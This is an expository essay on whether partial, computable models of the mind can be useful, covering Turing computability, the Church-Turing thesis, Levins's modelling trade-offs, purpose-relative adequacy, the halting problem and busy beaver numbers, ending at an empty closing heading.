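# Whether Partial, Computable Models of the Human Mind Can Be Useful

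## What it means to model a mind, and what "computable" means

A computational model of the mind is a set of rules or equations, usually written as a computer program, that researchers use to study some part of mental life. Psychologists use such models to work out why some people decide faster than others, and neuroscientists use them to predict what will happen when a group of brain cells stops firing. Nobody has a model of the whole mind, and some philosophers and scientists argue that nobody ever could, or at least not one that a computer could run. A more modest question is whether models that cover only part of the mind, and that a computer can run, are still useful. The answer depends a good deal on what "model" and "computable" mean, and both words have narrower meanings in this literature than in conversation.

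### Models and their targets

A model is something that people study in place of something else, called its target, because it resembles the target in ways that matter for their purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes a target as "a selected part or aspect of the world", so the modeller chooses what to model before any modelling begins.

A city's street map shows the roads roughly to scale, so a visitor can measure the walk from a station to a hotel with a ruler. A map of the same city's underground railway leaves out nearly all the streets and deliberately distorts distances. Its designer has straightened the winding lines and spaced the stations evenly, so two stations an inch apart on paper may be five minutes' walk from each other or several miles. The underground map is still the better one for a passenger who needs to know where to change trains,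 but a pedestrian who uses it to judge distances may have to walk much farther than expected.

Philosophers of science call such simplifications idealisations, and they distinguish leaving things out from distorting them. A model that only leaves things out can still be true of what it describes, but one that distorts is partly false, and its users need to know where. Many models do both. The standard model of the planets in classical mechanics leaves out almost everything except their positions over time, and it distorts their shape by treating them as perfect spheres.

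A false description can still teach us about the real thing. In one explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on models credits to the philosopher Ronald Laymon, a distortion is harmless if the target behaves more and more like the model as it comes closer to the model's assumptions. A model of frictionless ice is a safe guide to a real rink if smoother rinks give results closer to the model's. That condition can fail, because some systems behave quite differently at the limit than they do near it. Even an accurate scale model needs interpreting. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model ship through water cannot multiply the resistance they measure by a hundred to get the real ship's, because the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear.

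A partial model keeps some distinctions among the target's states and ignores others, as the underground map distinguishes the stations but not the streets between them. A complete model would keep every distinction and get all of the target's behaviour right. A model is adequate for a purpose when it is accurate enough for a stated use, across the cases that matter to that use.

### Turing machines and computable functions

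In 1936, when the mathematician Alan Turing gave "computable" its technical meaning, a computer was a clerk who did long calculations by rote. Turing asked what such a clerk needs and reduced the answer to an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into cells, each of which holds one symbol or is blank, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and a finite table of instructions determines everything it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* lists five parts of each instruction: the current state, the symbol under the head, the symbol to write there, the direction in which to move, and the next state.

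A machine can check whether a number is even with four instructions. The number is written on its tape as a row of strokes, and the machine starts at the leftmost stroke in the state "Even".

| Current state | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | stroke | stroke | right | Odd |
| Odd | stroke | stroke | right | Even |
| Even | blank | 1 | right | stop |
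| Odd | blank | 0 | right | stop |

Given three strokes, the machine moves from Even to Odd, back to Even, then to Odd again. When it reaches the blank cell at the end of the row, it writes 0 for "not even" and stops. The same four lines work for a row of any length.

In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns one output to each input. It is computable if some Turing machine reaches the correct output for every input after a finite number of steps. For example, the function that assigns 1 to even numbers and 0 to odd ones is computable, and so is the function that gives the *n*th decimal digit of π. Most functions are not computable. Each Turing machine is defined by a finite table of instructions, so all the machines can in principle be numbered. But there are too many functions on the whole numbers to number in this way, so some of them have no machine. The best-known example comes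 from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop.

Turing proved that some machines, called universal machines, can read the table of any other Turing machine and do what that machine would do. An ordinary laptop uses no tape or strokes, but it is a universal machine in every respect except its limited memory. "Computable" therefore means that an ordinary computer could do the computation, given enough time and memory.

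A computable problem can still take too much time or memory to solve in practice. For example, we can test whether a formula built from simple statements is always true by checking every combination of true and false for those statements. Ten statements have 1,024 combinations, but a hundred have more than 10³⁰, which is too many to ever check. A problem is tractable for a system if the system can solve it with the time and memory it can realistically use.

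### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

Turing gave an exact definition to capture an informal idea, that of a method anyone could follow without thinking. Logicians call such a method "effective". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions and yields its result in finitely many steps. A person with only pencil and paper could in principle carry it out without insight or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function for which there is an effective method. It has two names because the logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim.

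Logicians have good grounds for the thesis. Several tried to define effective calculation in very different formal languages, and every definition gave the same class of functions. Turing also argued from the limits of the clerk, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols and see only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance. Whether these arguments could prove the thesis is still disputed. Turing thought they could not, and placed a closely related claim somewhere "between a theorem and a definition".

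The thesis is about what a step-by-step procedure can do. It does not imply that a Turing machine can reproduce the behaviour of every physical system, though people often cite it as if it did. A careful version of that separate claim is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The claim is limited to a degree of accuracy because many physical quantities vary continuously, while a Turing machine works in discrete steps. This version may well be true, but that depends on the laws of physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis treats it as an open question. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a familiar equation can evolve from a computable starting point into behaviour that no Turing machine can approximate, though nobody knows whether a real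 wave could start that way.

Good philosophers have confused the two claims. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, held that a digital computer can obviously simulate the brain, since by "Church's thesis" it can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. But the thesis covers only steps that a clerk could carry out by rote, and whether the brain's workings can be described in such steps depends on facts about the brain. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the best-known arguments from the thesis to the conclusion that the mind computes, and judged them all unsound.

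### Four questions that people run together

Searle separated three questions that others had blurred: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a program, and whether a computer can simulate the brain. He gave them different answers. A slightly different division is more useful for judging models.

- Is the mind a computer?
- Is there a complete computable model of the mind?
- Are there useful computable models of the mind?
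- Would a running model of a mind itself be a mind?

The orbit of a planet shows why useful models do not settle whether the mind is a computer. To predict where Mars will be next year, an astronomer starts with its position and velocity today. Newton's law gives its acceleration towards the Sun as *GM*/*r*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun and *r* the distance between the two bodies. The astronomer multiplies that acceleration by a short interval, such as one day, adds the result to the velocity, and uses the new velocity to calculate the planet's position a day later. The astronomer then works out the acceleration at that position and repeats the process. After 365 rounds the forecast is fairly good, and a patient clerk could have produced it.

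Mars itself has no stored number for its position and no table of instructions. The astronomer chose the one-day interval and can halve it to get a better forecast without affecting Mars, because the computation is in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* says that rivers, rocks and planetary systems may all have good computational models, but "it doesn't follow" that any of them computes.

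Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) argue in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that calling a system modellable is a claim about what people can formalise, while calling it a computer is a claim about how it works. One of their examples is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by closing a valve as the weights swing outwards. An engineer could write a program to do the same job by measuring and correcting the engine's speed, but the governor has no such program, and the programmed version would do the job much worse.

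Whether a good enough computational model makes its target a computer depends on what counts as computing. On the loosest account, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a physical system computes whenever its changes of state can be matched, one for one, with the steps of a computation. A good enough model would then make its target a computer, but so many other things would qualify that if we label four successive temperatures of a rock warming in the morning sun 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock has "computed" an alternating sequence. Most philosophers who work on the problem therefore require more, for instance that the system would still have gone through the matching steps if it had started in a different state. The rock fails that test because what it does next depends on whether it is morning or evening. Piccinini (2007), in *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, concluded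 that the versions of "everything computes" that are true are too trivial to matter to the philosophy of mind.

The other questions are also separate from one another. Models of the mind could be useful even if none is complete, as is normal with maps. A mind could even have a complete computable model without being a computer, just as Mars could. Whether a running model of a mind would be a mind needs a separate argument, since a program that captured everything about a storm would not make anything wet.

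### The computational theory of mind and multiple realisability

Supporters of the computational theory of mind hold that the mind is literally a computing system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that they need not think the mind is programmable, as a laptop is, or that it has anything like a tape. They disagree about what sort of computing it does. Some think it manipulates sentence-like symbols, and others think it works like a network of simple connected units whose links change with experience. The evidence for the theory in Colombo's *Computational Theory of Mind* (2026) includes the success of artificial systems at reasoning and language, and the fruitfulness of computational models in psychology and neuroscience. The evidence from fruitful models looks weaker given that astronomy has many of them too, and they don't show that Mars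 is a computing system. Better evidence would have to concern how the brain itself works. Colombo describes one account on which the brain computes if one of its biological functions is to manipulate properties of nerve impulses, such as their rate or timing, according to an algorithm.

Multiple realisability is the claim that physically different systems can be in the same mental state, such as pain. Putnam pointed out in 1967 that octopuses, like people, seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different from ours, and that a silicon robot or a Martian might feel it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument that, if so, pain cannot be identical to any one kind of brain state. The computational theory of mind implies that multiple realisability is at least possible, since the same computation can run on different materials.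 But multiple realisability does not imply that the mind is computational. Mousetraps come in many materials and mechanisms, and nobody infers from this that catching mice is a computation. How much multiple realisation there is among living creatures is still debated.

### Marr's three levels

The standard way to sort models of the mind comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who set it out with Tomaso Poggio in 1976. Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. The machine for even numbers illustrates all three levels. It computes whether a number is even. It does this by switching between two states at every stroke, but a different machine could cross the strokes off in pairs and check whether one was left over. Either procedure could run on paper tape, on silicon, or in a person's head.

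Researchers can therefore model a mental capacity at one level and leave the others unspecified. A psychologist may describe the problem the visual system solves when it judges distance without having a view on the steps or cells involved. These gaps limit what a successful model can show. The two procedures for even numbers always give the same answers, so researchers could not tell from correct answers alone which one a person was using. They might be able to tell from the time taken or the pattern of mistakes.

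Colombo describes hypotheses at each level as constraining those at the others. For example, a nerve cell can fire at most about a thousand times a second. If a person recognises a face in half a second, they cannot be using a procedure that needs a million steps one after another, however well its answers match theirs.

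## The argument that a complex system needs many partial models

A psychologist who works at one of Marr's levels leaves the other two unspecified. Researchers who study other complex systems build similarly partial models, and several have argued that nobody could do better. Their argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. Every usable model of a complex system leaves something out.
2. What a model can safely leave out depends on its purpose.
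3. Purposes conflict, so changes that make a model better for one purpose often make it worse for another.
4. So no single usable model serves every purpose.
5. So people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for its purpose, and not by how much of its target it captures.

According to this argument, a complete model of a complex system might exist, but it would not be usable, because people could not build it, run it and learn from it. The argument is not specific to computers. If it is sound, we cannot reject a computable model of the mind just because it is incomplete, since every other usable model is incomplete too.

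### Why usable models leave things out

In 1945 Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, the founders of cybernetics, wrote that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat". Biologists still quote the line, for example in BioMed Central's *How to model a cat and how not* (2014). A material model is a physical stand-in, so the closest match to a cat is the cat itself. But a vet who wants to know whether a drug is safe for a cat gains nothing by trying it on that cat first, and the cat is no easier to understand. Rosenblueth and Wiener thought that people can grasp the world only by replacing parts of it with something simpler, so they called models "a central necessity of scientific procedure" (quoted in Today in Science History).

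In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins made a more detailed case about populations of animals and plants. He estimated that a faithful model of several species that compete, age and evolve together in a changing environment would need perhaps a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities. Some of the quantities would each take a lifetime to measure. The equations were too hard for the computers of the time, and a solution would have been an expression so complicated that it "would have no meaning for us". Computers are now far faster, so solving the equations is less of an obstacle, but someone still has to make the measurements, and extra speed doesn't make a simulation easier to understand.

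### What a model can leave out depends on its purpose

Contessa (2010), in *Scientific Models and Representation*, imagines a parent who wants to be sure that a toboggan won't go too fast for two toddlers. The forces on a real toboggan include the weight of a snowflake on a child's hair and the pull of every massive object in the universe. Rather than account for every force, the parent uses a textbook model in which a box slides down a frictionless slope. The box reaches the bottom at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *h* is the height of the hill and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared). For a five-metre hill, the speed is about ten metres per second.

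Snow isn't frictionless, but friction can only slow a toboggan that starts from rest, so the parent can treat the figure as an upper limit. The same model is useless for picking the winner of a toboggan race. The formula leaves out the riders' weight and the toboggan's shape, so it predicts a tie in every race on a given slope.

The statistician George Box later wrote that all models are wrong, but some are useful, which became a proverb among modellers. The philosopher Ronald Giere, who compared models with maps, added that any two things are similar in some way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, he therefore wanted the "relevant respects and degrees" of similarity to be specified for each model. For example, engineers who study flow through pipes treat water as a continuous fluid. Water actually consists of separate molecules, but the modelled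 fluid flows in nearly the same way as real water.

### Why purposes conflict

Levins wanted models to be general, realistic and precise, but thought no manageable model could maximize all three. Biologists therefore gave up different ones. Fisheries biologists often gave up generality. They carefully measured the few quantities that mattered to one population over a short time, and got precise predictions for that population only. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They used simple equations for predators and prey that ignored time lags and the effects of crowding, and hoped the errors would be small or cancel out.

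Levins preferred to give up precision. His own models were often graphs that showed only whether one quantity rose or fell with another, and they gave predictions such as "more in the tropics than in temperate regions". These models were too imprecise for setting a fishing quota, but an ecologist can study why uncertain environments favour species with varied habits without knowing the exact number of trout in one lake.

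Levins concluded that a good theory of a complex system is usually "a cluster of models". Some cover different aspects of the system, and others fill in details that a broader model takes for granted. The psychologist Allen Newell, by contrast, called for a single unified theory of the mind.

### What "adequate for a purpose" means

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defines a model as adequate for a purpose, in a certain type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes the users, their method and the circumstances. In one of Parker's examples, a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause, is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual procedure, can nearly always use it to predict whether the water will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. A single correct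 forecast would not be enough, because it might be luck.

On this definition, an accurate model can be inadequate. Its equations may be too complicated for users to find the explanation in them, or it may magnify small errors in its input data. Parker describes a study of flood policy in the Rhine delta in which planners needed to compare many policies within a five-year programme, so a slow model would not have been useful to them, however accurate it was.

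Some purposes also restrict how a model can reach the right answer. A forecaster who only wants the right answer can use a model in which two large errors cancel out, but a scientist who wants the right answer for roughly the right reasons needs a different model. Much of the disagreement about models of the mind comes from people with one of these purposes judging models built for the other.

### A partial model as a way of grouping states

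Some simple mathematics from Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, can make the term "partial model" exact. They set it out to criticise the biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed that complex systems, unlike machines, have no largest model. A measurement *f* gives a value to each state that a system can be in. States with the same value form a group, and the model is the set of these groups.

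Suppose that a person has only six states. They are awake or drowsy, and their mood is good, neutral or bad.

| | Good mood | Neutral mood | Bad mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Drowsy | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A model of alertness groups the states by row, into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. A model of mood groups them by column, into {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}.

One model refines another if each of its groups fits inside a single group of the other. For example, the mood model refines a cruder one that records only whether the person's mood is good. But neither the mood model nor the alertness model refines the other, because states 1 and 4 share a mood but differ in alertness, and states 1 and 2 are both awake but differ in mood. Chu and Ho call such models incompatible. This pair is "totally incompatible" because every mood occurs with every level of alertness, so learning that someone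 is drowsy does not rule out any mood.

Incompatible models, in this sense, are models with no ranking between them. The mood model has more groups, but that does not help an employer decide whether a driver is fit to work. The word "incompatible" is a little misleading, since the models do not contradict each other. A person can be drowsy and cheerful at once.

Someone who wants both kinds of information can record both values, which gives six groups of one state each. This is the coarsest model that refines the other two. It keeps every distinction, but only because the example is so small. If the person can also be hungry or not, there are twelve states, and the combined model of alertness and mood is partial again, with two states in each group. Thirty yes-or-no features would give more than a billion states. Chu and Ho prove that every system with finitely many states has a largest model,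 which keeps all the states apart, but this doesn't mean the model is usable.

Levins had described the same kind of grouping less formally. Population geneticists summarize the workings of an organism's genes in one number, its "fitness", and organisms with very different genes can have the same fitness. This makes the mathematics manageable, but nobody can infer the genes from the number. Levins therefore thought a general model needs more detailed models beside it to connect the summary with particular cases.

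### Which groupings predict their own future

A grouping can describe a system well and still be useless for predicting it. Suppose the person moves from one of the six states to another every twelve hours, always switching between awake and drowsy. If they were awake, their mood improves by one step, unless it is already good. If they were drowsy, it worsens by one step, unless it is already bad.

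| Now | Twelve hours later |
|---|---|
| Awake, good | Drowsy, good |
| Awake, neutral | Drowsy, good |
| Awake, bad | Drowsy, neutral |
| Drowsy, good | Awake, neutral |
| Drowsy, neutral | Awake, bad |
| Drowsy, bad | Awake, bad |

Someone who knows only that the person is awake can predict that they will be drowsy in twelve hours, awake again twelve hours after that, and so on. But knowing only that the person's mood is neutral isn't enough to predict their next mood, because it will be good if they are awake now and bad if they are drowsy, and the mood model groups those two states together.

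A grouping can be used to predict its own future only if any two states in the same group now are also in the same group at the next step. In symbols, if *T*(*x*) is the state that follows *x*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) must imply *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*T*(*y*)). If the changes are random, all the states in a group must have the same probability of moving to any given group. Of the 203 ways to group six states, only 30 meet the condition under this rule of change. Two of those are of no interest as partial models, because one puts all the states together and the other keeps them all apart.

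A modeller can sometimes fix a grouping that fails by adding a memory of earlier states. In this example, a mood diary is enough. If the last two entries are "neutral" and then "good", the person must have been awake at the first entry, so they are drowsy now and their mood will be neutral next. The other possible pairs of entries also determine the next mood. Real moods are less predictable, but psychologists face the same choice when a measurement's current value doesn't predict its next one. They can measure something else as well, keep a longer record, or settle for probabilities.

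The mood model is still the right one for a doctor who wants to know how a patient feels today. The condition applies only when someone wants to predict the future from the model alone.

### Do generality, realism and precision really conflict?

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued that Levins's trade-offs are not inevitable. Levins had not defined his three virtues, so they did. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, quotes their definitions. A model is more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it takes account of more variables known to have an effect, and precise if it predicts exact values. They then compared two equations for the growth of a population of size *N*:

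d*N*/d*t* = *rN*

d*N*/d*t* = *rN* + *αN*²

In the first equation, the population grows in proportion to its size, at a rate *r*. The second adds the effect of crowding, and *α* is negative if crowding slows growth. The second is more realistic, and it seems to lose no generality because it becomes the first when *α* is zero. Its predictions can also be as exact as those of the first.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, agreed that a model can improve in all three ways at once. A bad model has plenty of room to do this, but as it gets better, fewer changes improve it in all three ways, until improving it in one way makes it worse in another. Levins's claim was about models at that limit, so examples of models below the limit do not refute it.

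Levins also argued that zero is a special value of *α*. If *r* is 0.1 and *α* is −0.0001, the population levels off at 1,000, but if *α* is zero, it grows without end. A biologist who puts crowding into a model has to look for it and measure it in every population, including those where it turns out not to matter. Extra detail can even make a model less realistic. The statement that plants need nutrients is vague but true. If a modeller replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium, the model has more variables, but it now leaves out nitrogen, which plants also need.

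Later readers have mostly taken Levins to be describing a practical limit. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, replied to Orzack and Sober that Levins was writing about the practice of building models, and Plutynski agrees. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, goes further and says that Levins never denied that a model could maximise all three virtues, only that anyone could build one that did. That is hard to reconcile with the 1993 reply, in which Levins states flatly that it is not possible to maximise all three.

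The argument for many models needs only the practical version, since its first premise is about usable models. But practical limits change with better instruments or faster computers, and one model may then serve purposes that used to need two. Anyone who says that two purposes need separate models therefore has to show it in that particular case.

### Does adequacy for a purpose rule anything out?

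Orzack and Sober also worried that pluralism would put models beyond criticism. If different kinds of model have different aims, they are "answerable to their own standards", and choosing between them becomes a matter of taste. The philosopher Paul Teller, quoted in Downes's *Scientific Models* (2011), holds that "in principle, anything can be a model". If that is so, and every model is useful for something, calling a model useful doesn't distinguish it from any other.

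Parker considers defining a model as adequate if someone could at least sometimes achieve the purpose with it, but sets this definition aside in favour of a stricter one. Many models fail the stricter test. Contessa points out that a parent could let a ripe tomato stand for a toboggan, but could not use it to work out the toboggan's speed. A climate model without internal ocean dynamics cannot show how those dynamics will change as the planet warms, and Parker thinks researchers can reject it for that purpose before running it.

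Some climate models in a recent generation, known as CMIP6, predicted much more warming than decades of earlier research had. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), scientists examined these models further and then gave some of them less weight, or none, in estimates of future warming. They did not reduce the models' weight when estimating some other quantities. So a model can be inadequate for one purpose and acceptable for another, and scientists can find out which purposes it suits.

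This reply works only if the modeller states the purpose before the test. Otherwise, the modeller could switch to an easier purpose after every failure, and no model would ever count as bad. Parker suggests that when nobody can tell whether climate models predict warming to within a given margin, evaluators could ask the easier question of whether the models show what might happen. That is reasonable, as long as they still treat the harder question as open.

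Researchers also often cannot test a model in the use that matters. To check a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor, they would have to wait for a leak. They can try the model on other materials in other places, but success on flat ground is weak evidence about a reactor in the hills. Wallis (2026) raises a different difficulty: when the people who produce data are not the people who use them, as in microbiome research, adequacy for a purpose may be a poor way to evaluate models of the data.

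### Can models that contradict each other all be useful?

The models of alertness and mood were both true of the same person, but some useful models of a single target can't all be true. The philosopher Margaret Morrison's example was the atomic nucleus. The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of electrically charged fluid with surface tension. It gives a good account of alpha decay, in which a heavy nucleus emits a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. But according to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model*, the liquid-drop model cannot explain the spin of nuclei, or why nuclei with a "magic number" of protons or neutrons, such as 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126, are unusually stable.

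The shell model explains the magic numbers by treating the protons and neutrons as individual particles. No two particles of the same kind can occupy the same quantum state, so they fill a series of shells, and a nucleus with full shells is especially stable. Taken literally, the two models give incompatible descriptions of the nucleus. Peierls (1959), in *The Atomic Nucleus*, counted three such models, and Morrison later counted more than thirty.

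One reply is that physicists need not take the models literally. Inglis (1969), in *Nuclear models*, described each as a simplification that can be useful "in appropriate circumstances". The liquid-drop model is good for calculating alpha decay, and the shell model is good for explaining magic numbers. These two claims are consistent even though the models conflict.

Morrison did not think this was enough. Engineers who treat water as continuous know why the approximation works, because the molecules are tiny compared with the pipe. In Morrison's view, the conflict between nuclear models showed that physicists lacked a proper theoretical understanding of the nucleus, and calling each model a "perspective" did not supply one. This seems right, and it limits what the argument for many models can justify. Two models of how people make decisions could both predict well while giving contradictory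 accounts of what happens in the brain. A researcher could use both for prediction, but at least one would be wrong as an explanation.

Sometimes, though, disagreement between models is useful. Levins recommended building several models that share a core assumption but simplify everything else differently. If they all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of the simplifications. Levins wrote, "Hence our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, three quite different models led to the conclusion that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. By contrast, some simple equations implied that fast-breeding species have smaller populations on average, but Levins could reverse that result by adding one term for deaths from an outside predator.

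Orzack and Sober objected that if all the models are false, their agreement proves nothing. Levins answered by separating the models' shared core, *C*, from their different simplifications, *V*₁, *V*₂, *V*₃ and so on. If *C* implies a result *R* when combined with each simplification, and the simplifications cover every admissible possibility, then *C* implies *R* by itself. In practice the list is never complete, so agreement gives some confidence that *C* implies *R* but doesn't prove it. Agreement also shows only what follows from *C*, and observation is needed to determine whether *C* is true.

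## The halting problem as a test case: computable models of something that is not computable

The argument for many partial models does not depend on whether the target is computable. Still, someone might accept it for fish populations but doubt that a program could teach us much about something no program can fully reproduce. Mathematics is a good place to test this doubt, because mathematicians can prove that a target is non-computable and then work out exactly how much of it a program gets right. This section uses the halting problem, the best-known non-computable case.

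### Why no program can solve the halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, but one that counts up until it reaches the largest whole number never does. To solve the halting problem, someone would have to write a single program that takes any program and its input and always correctly determines whether that program halts on that input.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. The proof begins by assuming that someone has written such a program, called D.

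1. Use D to build another program, Q. Given the text of any program *p*, Q uses D to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text.
2. If D's answer is "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If D's answer is "never halts", Q stops at once.
3. Now run Q on its own text. If Q stops, D's answer was "never halts", which was wrong. If Q runs forever, D's answer was "halts", which was also wrong.

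D gives a wrong answer either way, so no program does what D was supposed to do.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether another will ever print a given symbol. This problem is equivalent to the halting problem, and most textbooks credit his paper with the halting result, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the machines in the paper run forever by design. Stephen Kleene published the halting version in 1952, and Martin Davis named it in 1958. Strachey (1965) published a proof in a short letter to a computing journal, after forgetting the one Turing had explained to him in a railway carriage twelve years earlier.

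The proof rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program halts, but it does not identify a particular program for which nobody can discover the answer. In an endless list of all programs, each marked "halts" or "never halts", every entry is definite, but no program can fill in the whole list.

### How much of the list a program can get right

Any finite portion of the list has a correct computable model. For ten programs, there are 1,024 ways to fill in the answers, and one of them is right. A program that stores the right answers is computable, whatever those answers are, but finding them is hard.

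Running the programs gives some of the answers. Suppose a researcher starts a thousand programs, marks them all "never halts", and changes the mark to "halts" whenever a program stops. The marks can only get more accurate over time, because a program that has stopped cannot start again. Every "halts" is final, but a "never halts" may only mean that the researcher has not waited long enough. Logicians call the set of halting programs "computably enumerable", as in *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015), because a program with endless time could list all its members.

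If the researcher knew that exactly 612 of the thousand programs halt, they could wait until 612 had stopped and be sure that the other 388 never would. But no program can work out this count for every batch, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem.

More surprisingly, the halting problem can be decided for almost all programs in one standard model. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) studied Turing machines whose tape has a left-hand end. If the head tries to move past that end, the computation stops but does not count as having halted. They found a fast program that decides whether these machines halt, and the share of *n*-state machines it works for approaches 100% as *n* grows.

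This works because a large machine picked at random spends its early steps in states it has not been in before, so its head is equally likely to move left or right at each of those steps. A head that starts at the left-hand end of the tape and moves at random falls off on the first step half the time, and within a hundred steps about 92% of the time. If it kept moving at random, it would be certain to fall off eventually. The program only has to run each machine for a few steps and check whether the head falls off.

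The proof does not work if the tape is endless in both directions. For those machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov could settle only the roughly 13.5% that contain no instruction to halt. They also compared their result with counting every possible text as a computer program, which would make nearly all programs trivial because they contain typing errors. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, later proved that no program can decide halting on any set of inputs whose share approaches 100% fast enough. Programs that people write for a purpose are not random and rarely fall off the tape, so success on "almost all" cases is of little use until someone has checked that they include the cases people care about.

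### The busy beaver numbers

The mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game in 1962 that shows how far the correct finite tables can reach. Take all the Turing machines that have *n* states and use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start each of them on a tape full of 0s. Some run forever. Of those that halt, the one that takes the most steps is a "busy beaver", and *S*(*n*) is its number of steps. This is a busy beaver with two states:

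| Current state | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | – | – | halt |

It starts in state A and halts on its sixth step, so *S*(2) is 6. Anyone who knows *S*(*n*) can determine whether any *n*-state machine halts by running it for *S*(*n*) steps, because a machine that is still running after that will never halt.

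The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Radó wrote in 1963 that the case of four states looked "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady solved it, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of whose members had no university post, proved it in 2024. They reduced about 16.7 trillion possible machines to 181,385,789 by removing duplicates and machines that differ only in instructions they never reach. They then proved which of these halt, and wrote the whole argument in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), volunteers finished translating the proof for a second checker, Lean, in July 2026, and the AI model Claude did much of the work.

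Most of the work was proving that machines never halt, and the group did this largely with partial models. They described a larger but simpler collection of situations that includes every situation the machine can reach, rather than following the machine exactly. If none of these is a halting situation, and each leads only to others in the collection, the machine must run forever. A rough description of a machine can therefore be enough to prove that it never halts. These methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed separate proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop.

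A six-state machine found in June 2025 halts only after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. The much smaller record from 2022 already had too many digits to write out, even with one on every atom in the universe (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

Whether some six-state machines halt depends on hard problems about numbers. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces a number *x* with 3*x*/2 if *x* is even and (3*x* − 1)/2 if it is odd, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails, the probability of this, written as a decimal, has more than 224 million zeros after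 the point. That would satisfy most scientists, but it is not a proof, and Blanchard and colleagues mention that bad probabilistic models can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when it never does. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 six-state machines as still undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent ones once.

These numbers have no general computable formula, or even a computable upper limit. If they had such a limit, a program could solve the halting problem by running each machine for that many steps and checking whether it had halted. Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* also gives a direct proof that *S*(*n*) eventually overtakes every computable function *f*(*n*). For any such function, someone can build a machine that writes down *n*, computes *f*(*n*), and then runs for more than *f*(*n*) steps before halting. The number of states it needs grows only like the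 number of digits in *n*, so for large *n* it needs fewer than *n* states. The busy beaver with *n* states runs at least as long, so *S*(*n*) is greater than *f*(*n*).

Mathematicians also cannot prove everything about the finite tables. In October 2026 Vladimir Reshetnikov presented a 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and halts if it finds one. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* explains that if the theory is sound, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. It therefore cannot prove the value of *S*(215). A correct table for 215-state machines exists, and a program could store it, but nobody could prove it correct without going beyond the usual axioms.

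### A computable part of a non-computable whole

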